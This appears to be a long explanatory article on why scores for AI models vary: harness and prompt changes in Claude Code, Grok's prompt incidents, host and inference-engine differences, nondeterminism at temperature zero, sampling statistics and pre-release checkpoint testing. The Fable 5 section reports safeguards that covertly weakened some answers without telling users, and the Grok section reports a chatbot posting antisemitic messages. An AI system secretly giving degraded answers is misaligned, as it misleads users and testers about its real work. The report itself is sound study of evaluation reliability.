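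Someone who tested "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" that spring could therefore have tested any of these configurations:

| Date in 2026 | Default effort | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | High | None |
| March 4 to 26 | Medium | None |
| March 26 to April 7 | Medium | Lost reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour |
| April 7 to 10 | High | Lost reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour |
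| April 10 to 16 | High | None |
| April 16 to 20 | High | Length limits in the system prompt |

The weights were the same throughout. The dates also explain why users disagreed about what was wrong. Someone who never left a session idle would not have encountered the bug.

Anthropic's internal evaluations and its staff's own use of Claude Code did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Many employees used test builds rather than the customer version. Two unrelated experiments made the lost-reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried an external build. The bug also got through human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. Few tests leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it. Anthropic's pre-release evaluations of the length limits were too narrow to show the harm.

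Anthropic's API was unaffected. All three changes concerned what Claude Code sent to the API, so a tester using a different harness would have missed them. The test result could have been accurate for Opus 4.6 over the API but misleading for a company whose programmers used Claude Code.

Users had better evidence in their own logs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude more often edited code without researching it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The audit doesn't establish the cause, but its findings fit Anthropic's account.

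Anthropic again denied degrading its models on purpose. That is true of the bug, and Anthropic had no reason to expect harm from the length limits. The lower effort setting is less clear-cut, because Anthropic knew it would slightly reduce quality and decided that the speed was worth it. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that saving money was the real reason for clearing old reasoning. Anthropic's report does mention cost, but as a saving for users. The denial seems fair if it means that Anthropic did not set out to make Claude worse, though not every change that did so was an accident.

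Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to introduce risky changes gradually and to have more staff use the public version. Some users just wanted to be told when the prompt changed. One complained to other developers that Anthropic had published benchmark results and then changed the prompt without telling anyone.

### Grok's system prompt

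The prompt problems in Claude Code were mild compared with two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and started publishing its prompts so that outsiders could inspect them.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI attributed them to an update, live for 16 hours, that restored old instructions, including ones not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause. A safety test of the same model over the API, with the tester's own system prompt, would probably have found neither problem.

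### Hidden safeguards and hidden routing

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards designed to make some answers worse without notifying the user. They applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems used to train large models. Anthropic worried that Fable would speed up other developers whose models might be just as dangerous and have weaker safeguards.

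These safeguards weakened Fable's own answers, whereas the cybersecurity and biology classifiers hand requests to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording of the safety report, which listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra or altered weights, so if it was used, some users were in effect using slightly different weights from everyone else.

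Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That is very little for ordinary users, but a test of whether Fable can help build AI systems might consist almost entirely of affected requests. The tester would have received deliberately weakened answers under Fable's name and could easily have concluded that the model was bad at the work.

Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and users could not tell when it applied to them. The policy drew fierce criticism, including from some former Anthropic employees. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert calling it "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried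 to do the same.

Within about a day, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguards visible. It explained that it had wanted to release Fable quickly, and that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for ways around it, so it has to be robust. It also said that an invisible safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, with few false alarms (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

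The reasoning makes sense as engineering, but a tester can't allow for a weakened answer that looks like any other, as they could for a visible false alarm. Anthropic warned that under the new policy users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. By June 11, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the new arrangement, which treated these requests like flagged cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 kept its name and weights, but a test of its AI research skills from its first day could no longer be compared with one from later that month.

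The episode also makes Anthropic's earlier denials less reassuring. The Fable safeguards contradict the company's April 2026 claim that it never intentionally degrades its models, at least for the requests the safeguards covered. They don't contradict its narrower 2025 statement, which ruled out lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Routing can be just as hard to see. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code passed parts of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and showed this only in its detailed logs. A programmer watching the screen might notice a drop in quality, but an automated system could carry a bad result through several more steps before anyone noticed. The French government runs a platform where people compare different models' answers. Its report, *compar:IA* (2026), acknowledges that the platform cannot verify whether a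 closed model's answer comes from that model alone or also involves routing, tools or other processing.

### One open model, many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model. A tester can then compare hosts that all say they run the same weights, and the scores sometimes differ widely. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that differences in how testers access a model make scores hard to compare. Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. According to The Decoder, accuracy was around 80% at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options.

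Numerical precision is one cause. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and a host can round them to 8 bits or fewer, which is called quantization. The model then needs less memory and usually runs faster, but the rounding slightly changes its calculations. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The six endpoints with 8-bit versions scored on average 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit ones on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another, AIME 2025. These figures are rough, because AIME has only 30 questions a year and the paper gives the largest gap between endpoints on it as both 12.5 and 9.5 points.

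Some hosts advertise the lower precision in the product's name, but others may not disclose it, as *compar:IA* notes. Lower precision probably can't explain a fall from 80% to below 40%. Errors in settings and formatting can cause far larger drops than lower precision can.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured these effects by running five small and medium-sized open models on five inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text from them. They also ran the models on the widely known transformers library as a reference. They kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same, set the temperature to zero, and processed one request at a time.

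All but a few of the gaps were small. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 78.5% when run with the reference library. It scored within 0.3 points of that on three engines, but only 73.5% on LMDeploy and 61.9% on Ollama, which is popular for running models on personal computers.

The researchers traced most of Ollama's deficit to two default settings. Ollama added a token marking the start of the text, although the prompt had already been formatted for the model. Removing this token raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse earlier tokens. The penalty is unsuitable for mathematics, where the working has to repeat the same numbers. Turning it off raised accuracy by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the deficit, so they presumably overlap.

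Accuracy alone understated the difference between Ollama and the reference library, which gave different answers to 27% of the questions. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine.

Correcting the defaults did not remove every difference. Engines also save time by reusing earlier calculations and doing arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding. Pape and colleagues found that these shortcuts could move a score by a few points, but in no consistent direction. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, within a single engine, changing only the routine for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, altered the text of 39% to 55% of answers.

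Researchers rarely record any of this. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers in which researchers ran open models themselves but released no code, and only 36% of those papers named the inference engine.

### Chat templates and tool calls

A model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template converts a conversation into that form, adding markers that show who is speaking. To use a tool, such as a search engine, the model writes a request as text, and a parser extracts the tool's name and inputs. A mistake in the template or the parser can make a model appear much less capable than it is.

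This happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the vLLM engine. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 successful tool calls in a test of 4,000 requests, with no formatting errors. With the published weights on vLLM, the engineer got 218. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the causes:

- The template should have ended each prompt with a marker telling the model that it was its turn to answer. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only those settings that the template software explicitly declared, and this one wasn't declared. Without the marker, the model often just continued the conversation as plain text.
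- vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure. The template did not expect one and printed its code into the prompt.
- The parser required a tool call to have an identifier in Moonshot's exact format. If the model wrote "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", the parser failed and threw away a usable call.

After corrections to the template, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 still failed, partly because the model sometimes tried to use tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens that the model can generate. The service also converts old tool identifiers to the right format before passing them to the model. Moonshot's near-perfect results therefore depended on both the weights and software that other hosts did not necessarily have.

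Hosts keep adjusting these parts after launch. In the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, the hosting company Groq told customers that it had made its parser detect failed tool calls more aggressively. These failures should now return an error, so the customer's software can retry. A test harness that retries after errors could therefore give Kimi K2 a higher score than before, with the same weights on the same host.

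Moonshot now publishes a set of tests for checking other hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many strange benchmark scores for an earlier model, K2 Thinking, came from the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 for thinking mode on its own API, so testers can't set it to zero. It then found that differences between its API and other hosts were "widespread". Moonshot competes with those hosts, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but Epoch AI's results for GLM-4.6 also suggest that hosts differ.

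A limit on the length of answers can lower a model's score as much as a faulty template. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosts of a newer model, GLM-5.2. Some hosts cut off the answer before the model had finished reasoning, and on one difficult test the most restrictive endpoints scored at most half as much as the reference. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis sets the reference by running the model on its own deployment. The company also dates every result and retests the endpoints periodically, because a host that matches the reference one month may not match it the next.

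## Why identical prompts get different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt can get different answers even when the provider changes nothing. At ordinary temperatures, this happens because the software picks each token partly at random. But a prompt often gets many different answers even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most likely token and should give only one answer. The main cause is the way computers add numbers.

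### From a rounding error to a different answer

A computer stores each number with a limited count of significant digits, about 16 in the most common format. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ exactly would take 22 digits, so the computer rounds the sum to 10²⁰ and the 0.1 disappears. The result of a longer sum therefore depends on which step comes first:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the engineer Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. In another demonstration, the program repeatedly shuffled and added eight numbers that should sum to zero and got 102 different totals, all close to zero.

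A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and a chip can divide each list among its cores in different ways. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is exactly 1,012. If one core adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If two cores take half the list each, they get 1,000 and 8, and the combined 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

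Parallel cores finishing at unpredictable times are rarely the reason the order changes, although many engineers had assumed they were. Their timing can change the order in some operations, but software that generates text rarely uses those operations. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bit-for-bit identical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports similar measurements on two widely used software packages and traces the exceptions to certain routines for quantized weights.

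The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does change. Batching is much more efficient than handling requests one at a time. Kernels, the small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, usually divide their work differently depending on batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small one, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores, which changes the rounding.

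The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If they all sent the same requests at the same times, the server would give the same answers. Each user sees only their own prompt, so the answers appear to vary at random. Google's TPUs and ordinary processors have the same problem.

Most of these differences are too small to matter, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a model choosing between "eggs" and "butter". A slightly different rounding error puts the other word ahead, and the rest of the answer can then be completely different.

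Longer answers are more likely to diverge. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, about 1% of ten-token answers and 63% of thousand-token answers would differ from the usual answer.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 runs produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

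All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They then diverged on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct answers, so at least 72 must come from later differences among the answers that said "Queens".

When the company replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the variation on this server.

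The differences among the 80 answers may hardly matter to a user asking about a physicist's life, but an automatic grader that checks for the word "Queens" would have marked eight answers wrong.

### How batch-invariant kernels work

Batch invariance means that a request's numerical result doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Operations that treat each number separately already have this property in most software. It is harder to achieve in operations that add up many numbers, which in a typical model are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

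Normalisation rescales a list of numbers by its root mean square, so the kernel has to add up the squares. The simplest fix is to have one core do the whole sum for each list, whatever the batch size. Some cores then sit idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

In matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. Fast software divides this work into blocks in different ways depending on the batch. The batch-invariant version uses the same block sizes and chip instructions every time. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, it ran at about 80% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library.

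Attention is harder to make consistent because it adds up information from all the earlier tokens, and servers don't always process those tokens together. They may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier turn. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are already stored when 48 new ones arrive. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four blocks, so the sums differ even though the text is the same.

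The remedy is to store the new tokens alongside the old ones before computing attention, and then fix the size of each piece of the sum. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number when more are free. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, which here leaves a last piece of 232. The pieces and the order in which the kernel adds them then stay the same at any level of traffic.

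### The price of identical answers

The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. Thinking Machines Lab's server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the standard vLLM software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to attention. Within weeks, the open-source engine SGLang also had a deterministic mode. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

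Larger models under live traffic can slow down far more. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, compared both engines' deterministic modes with their standard settings, and also tested a faster method of their own, called Detent:

| Test | Software | Time compared with standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | Modified vLLM | 1.6 times |
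| LMSYS, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | SGLang | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Xin and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | SGLang | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Xin and colleagues, two larger models, four GPUs | SGLang | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, two larger models, four GPUs | vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, two larger models, four GPUs | Detent | 1.01 to 1.22 times |

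The worst figures come partly from overloaded servers, where requests queued because the slower software fell behind. When the researchers lowered the request rate to suit each system, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent in the two cases they describe.

Detent is faster because many quick kernels are already batch-invariant on their own. Answers vary because the engine switches between these kernels as the batch changes. Detent fixes the few values that determine the choice of kernel and tunes them for the expected traffic before the server starts. If the actual traffic differs, the server can become much slower, up to about four times slower in one test, but the answers stay the same.

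*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on that model, describes batch-invariant kernels for training and serving that add negligible overhead when generating text, so determinism may not have to slow models down much. But DeepSeek wanted determinism for debugging and consistent training, and its use of these kernels doesn't amount to a promise that API customers will get identical answers.

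Much of the demand for reproducible output comes from reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another trains the model on them. If the two programs round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same answers, and training can collapse. Xin and colleagues saw one standard run collapse this way, while the same recipe with Detent stayed stable. People who test models may get better tools because developers needed them for training.

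### Deterministic modes and seeds in late 2026

Both open-source engines now offer determinism as an option that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. Its list of validated models includes gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 but not DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2, although unlisted models may also work. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the engineer monishver11, describes a test that failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 chips even with batch invariance turned on.

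A tester who wants random sampling that someone else can repeat also needs a seed, a number that determines the random draws. The same seed guarantees the same answer only if the model's probabilities are also identical. If the batch changes them slightly, the same draw can select a different token.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says that in deterministic mode, the same seed always gives the same response. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method, such as always taking the most likely token. The answers stayed the same when every request used ordinary sampling, which a tester can ensure on a private server but not on one shared with strangers.

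The large commercial API providers promise less, and some have withdrawn controls they once offered. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that identified the serving setup. According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, answers would "mostly be identical" if the fingerprint and all the settings matched, though the fingerprint might change a few times a year. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns in *Reproducible output* that some variation is "not uncommon" even when both the seed and the fingerprint match.

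OpenAI has since deprecated both features. Its current reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists them, with a warning that determinism "is not guaranteed". However, the page's sample response from GPT-6.2 Astra contains no fingerprint. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user pointed out that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting.

Anthropic's *Class*, a page of documentation for programmers, says that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature except 1. Even on the models that still accept a temperature of zero, it says, results aren't fully deterministic. Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists neither temperature nor a seed among its parameters. Anyone testing one of the newest Claude models therefore has to plan for answers that vary between runs.

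### What batch invariance leaves open

Batch-invariant kernels make answers repeatable on one setup. *Bit-Exact* measured results that matched to the last bit only when the chip model, software versions, quantization and division of the model among chips were all the same. Xin and colleagues give a similar warning about Detent, whose answers can also change when an operator retunes it. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, so batch-invariant kernels on each would not by themselves make answers match across the three.

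Numerical precision determines how large the rounding errors are. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy varied substantially in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and moderately in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits. It hardly varied with 32-bit numbers. Reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, varied more than others.

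Bfloat16 is so coarse that near ties are common. Between 8 and 16 it can represent only multiples of 1/16, and a score difference of 1/16 makes one token about 6% more probable than another. If a host stored the final scores in this format, tokens with probabilities of 31% and 30% might come out exactly equal or in the wrong order. Using 32-bit numbers would mostly solve the problem but doubles the memory a model needs, so large providers are unlikely to do it just to make testing easier.

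With some 8-bit formats, the software has to choose a scale before rounding, and some systems choose one scale for the whole batch. Other users' requests then affect how coarsely the software rounds a tester's numbers. Fixing the order of the sums doesn't prevent this.

An agent, a model that uses tools in a loop, can also get different results because its environment has changed between runs. A search engine may return a new page, a website may go down, or a program may take slightly longer and exceed a time limit. The model then reads different text, so its next step may differ even with deterministic kernels. Testers can reduce this variation by using saved web pages and fixed software environments, but the test then measures how the agent behaves under those fixed conditions.

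### How far scores move between identical runs

When the wording of a model's output changes, the final answer usually stays the same. Xin and colleagues gave two models the 1,319 GSM8K mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with temperature zero and SGLang's standard settings. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points for either model because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

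Refusals rarely change either. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* reports that batching changed the grade on 0.51% of safety questions. But when the researchers checked the 63 candidate cases, only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which lowered the corrected rate to 0.16%. The rest were presumably differences in wording that caused grading errors. Batching is therefore unlikely to explain why a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests in one test and 80% in the next.

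Agents are much less stable because they take many steps, and an early difference can change everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check whether the agent's repair works. They used two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

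The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Temperature zero did nothing to reduce the spread:

| Model and harness | Average and standard deviation, recommended temperature | Average and standard deviation, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
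| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero tried to fix the same bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run began to write that it would search for a particular piece of code, and the other that it would check the source code. The first run then looked in only one file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

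Temperature zero delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler harness, the typical pair diverged at token 56 instead of token 5, but a delay of 51 tokens hardly helps when an agent goes on to write thousands more.

Results on individual tasks can be even less stable than the total. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of one coding model on 980 web development tasks at temperature zero. Between the runs, 113 tasks, or 11.5%, changed between pass and fail. A second model changed on 12.7% of its tasks. A company that cares about one task shouldn't conclude much from a model passing it once.

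Strong models can get very steady results on easier tests. *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully completed 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times out of five, and it never fully completed the other six. Even so, the standard deviation of its score was 1.8 points, because each task is worth two points.

Rankings can also stay largely the same when scores vary a good deal between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can make programs run faster. When identical agents were run in three rounds, their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents close together in the ranking swapped places.

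### How many runs a comparison needs

A tester can work out how much of this noise to expect. Suppose a test has n fixed tasks and the model passes task i with probability p_i. A single attempt at that task has variance p_i(1 − p_i), which is zero if the model always passes or always fails and largest, at 0.25, if it passes half the time. If the tester runs every task K times and the attempts are independent, the variance of the average score is:

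Var(score) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / (n²K)

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 tasks. It has an independent 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and it always gets the same result on each of the other 100. The first 100 tasks each have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the task variances add up to 100 × 0.25 = 25. The variance of the average score from one run is this sum divided by 200², or 25 / 40,000 = 0.000625, which gives a standard deviation of 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

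To compare two versions of the model, the tester has to allow for noise in both scores. The standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 2.5, or about 3.5 points. If the two versions perform equally well, the difference will be within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time, so with one run per version, any gap of less than about 7 points is within the noise. Averaging ten runs per version lowers that threshold to about 2.2 points.

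A gap just outside the noise is still easy to miss, because a real difference of 7 points will often show up as 5. The last column of this table gives the difference that a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Runs per version | Standard deviation of a score | Differences within the noise | Real difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | Up to 6.9 points | 9.9 points |
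| 5 | 1.1 points | Up to 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | Up to 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 25 | 0.5 points | Up to 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

Finding a two-point change in this example takes 25 runs of each version, or 10,000 attempts in total, which is expensive for agents that work for hours. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that their own, less noisy test needs about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Some benchmarks now require repeated attempts. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five at each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

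Half the tasks could plausibly be unstable. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of the open model GLM-5.1 on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on 16. A scenario with mixed results need not have a 50% pass rate, though. One that the model passes nine times out of ten contributes 0.09 to the sum in the formula, about a third as much as one it passes half the time.

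One run can't show which tasks are unstable, since each task either passes or fails. Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of how much the score varies between runs. If a task passes with probability p, the chance that its result changes between two runs is 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks that changed estimates the average of p(1 − p). The *WatchPoint* figure of 11.5% gives an average of about 0.058, and with 980 tasks this implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the score from one run.

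That is probably too low, because the changes came in clusters, with five to seven in each of the worst-affected projects. Tasks in the same project may succeed or fail together, but the formula treats them as independent. Runs minutes apart on the same server can also be more alike than runs a week apart.

The formula covers only the noise on these particular tasks. Estimating how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind adds uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage includes both. If the model in the example averages 50%, the usual formula gives 3.5 points for a single run instead of 2.5. The smaller figure is the right one for comparing two versions on the same 200 tasks.

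### Whether identical answers are the right goal

Some researchers think that making models deterministic is a mistake. *Stochastic CHAOS*, whose subtitle calls variability "the heartbeat" of artificial cognition, is the most emphatic statement of this view. Its language is overblown, but there is a good argument against relying on deterministic tests. A repeatable answer is still only one of the answers a model might give, and a regulator needs to know about the others.

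Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions 1% of the time in response to some prompt. A tester who fixes the seed has a 99% chance of getting a safe answer, and will then get that same answer every time they repeat the prompt. A tester who draws 300 independent answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one. With millions of users, the dangerous answer will come up many times.

Testing at temperature zero can also misrepresent the performance users get. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A regulator who relied on the second figure would have underestimated the model by about a third and still not had a repeatable result.

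The average also doesn't show how consistently a model solves the same problem. With the other harness, at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying until something works, and the 15.5% figure for a hospital that needs the same task done properly every day.

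Determinism is compatible with random sampling. A tester can turn on batch invariance, run the model at its normal temperature and use a published list of 100 seeds. The answers then vary as they would for users, but a second laboratory with the same setup can reproduce each one. If its results differ, the cause is a change in the setup rather than chance. Repeatable answers could also help prove which model produced them.

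Even when models are deterministic, a single run isn't enough to compare two versions. Suppose each version in the 200-task example gives perfectly repeatable answers. The new version has slightly different weights, so its near ties break differently, and each of the 100 coin-flip tasks is in effect flipped again. A five-point gap between the two scores would appear every time anyone repeated the test, but it could still be due to chance.

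## Evaluations run before the release version exists

Tests that inform the decision to release a model must run before the release, when the final version may not exist yet. Outside evaluators therefore often receive an earlier checkpoint. Their results appear next to the released model's name, but come from testing a version with different weights and often different safeguards.

Evaluations run before the release version exists mainly because developers keep training until shortly before release, and a thorough evaluation can take weeks. When the US and British governments' AI institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they ran a practice set of tasks, read through the results, fixed prompts and software, ran the full set, found more faults and ran everything again. To do all of this on the final weights, a developer would have to delay releasing a finished model.

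Developers often finish the safeguards last. GPT-5.6 Sol has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, and OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each model, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model. Four private organisations began attacking the GPT-5.6 safeguards on June 3, 2026, five weeks before OpenAI published the card, and OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to what they found.

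Some tests also have to run before the release version exists, because a developer's own staff use a new model before the public does. Before allowing internal use of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, which looks for behaviour the developers did not intend.

### OpenAI's o1

Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on December 5, 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute) jointly tested an early version. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), that version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors, so the published scores reflect those changes. The early version also lacked some safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version.

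The results were mixed. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, o1 solved 45% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best other model. On the British institute's own tasks at the level of a "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% and the best other model 90%. The remaining faults may have lowered o1's scores, since the institutes thought a version better at using tools might do better on many of the evaluations. They sensibly made no claims about other versions of o1, so it was still unclear how the released model would have scored.

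It is unclear even which version of o1 the institutes tested. They gave dated API identifiers for the four models they compared with o1, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but none for o1. They call it a pre-deployment version on one page and "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024" on the next. The second description probably refers to the product, not the checkpoint. Someone who wanted to repeat the work would not have known which version of o1 to ask for.

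METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' capabilities and risks, also tested an earlier checkpoint. Mowshowitz summarizes its main findings in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). In a harness tailored to the model, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so it could not easily fix this.

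The mismatch became public when the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on many of OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run its "preparedness" evaluations, which look for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well. He said the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way. Mowshowitz objected that a document meant to check whether o1 was dangerous largely reported tests of a weaker version. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had no substantive answer two days later.

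OpenAI's system card for o1 named two checkpoints, a nearly final one and the December 5 release. It argued that results from the first still applied to the second because both came from the same base model and the training in between had brought only incremental improvements, such as following instructions and formats better.

That argument is reasonable for some tests. A little more training in following instructions won't add much to a model's knowledge of virology, so its score on factual questions should hardly change. The argument is much weaker for agents, because one badly formatted tool call can end a task the model could otherwise have completed.

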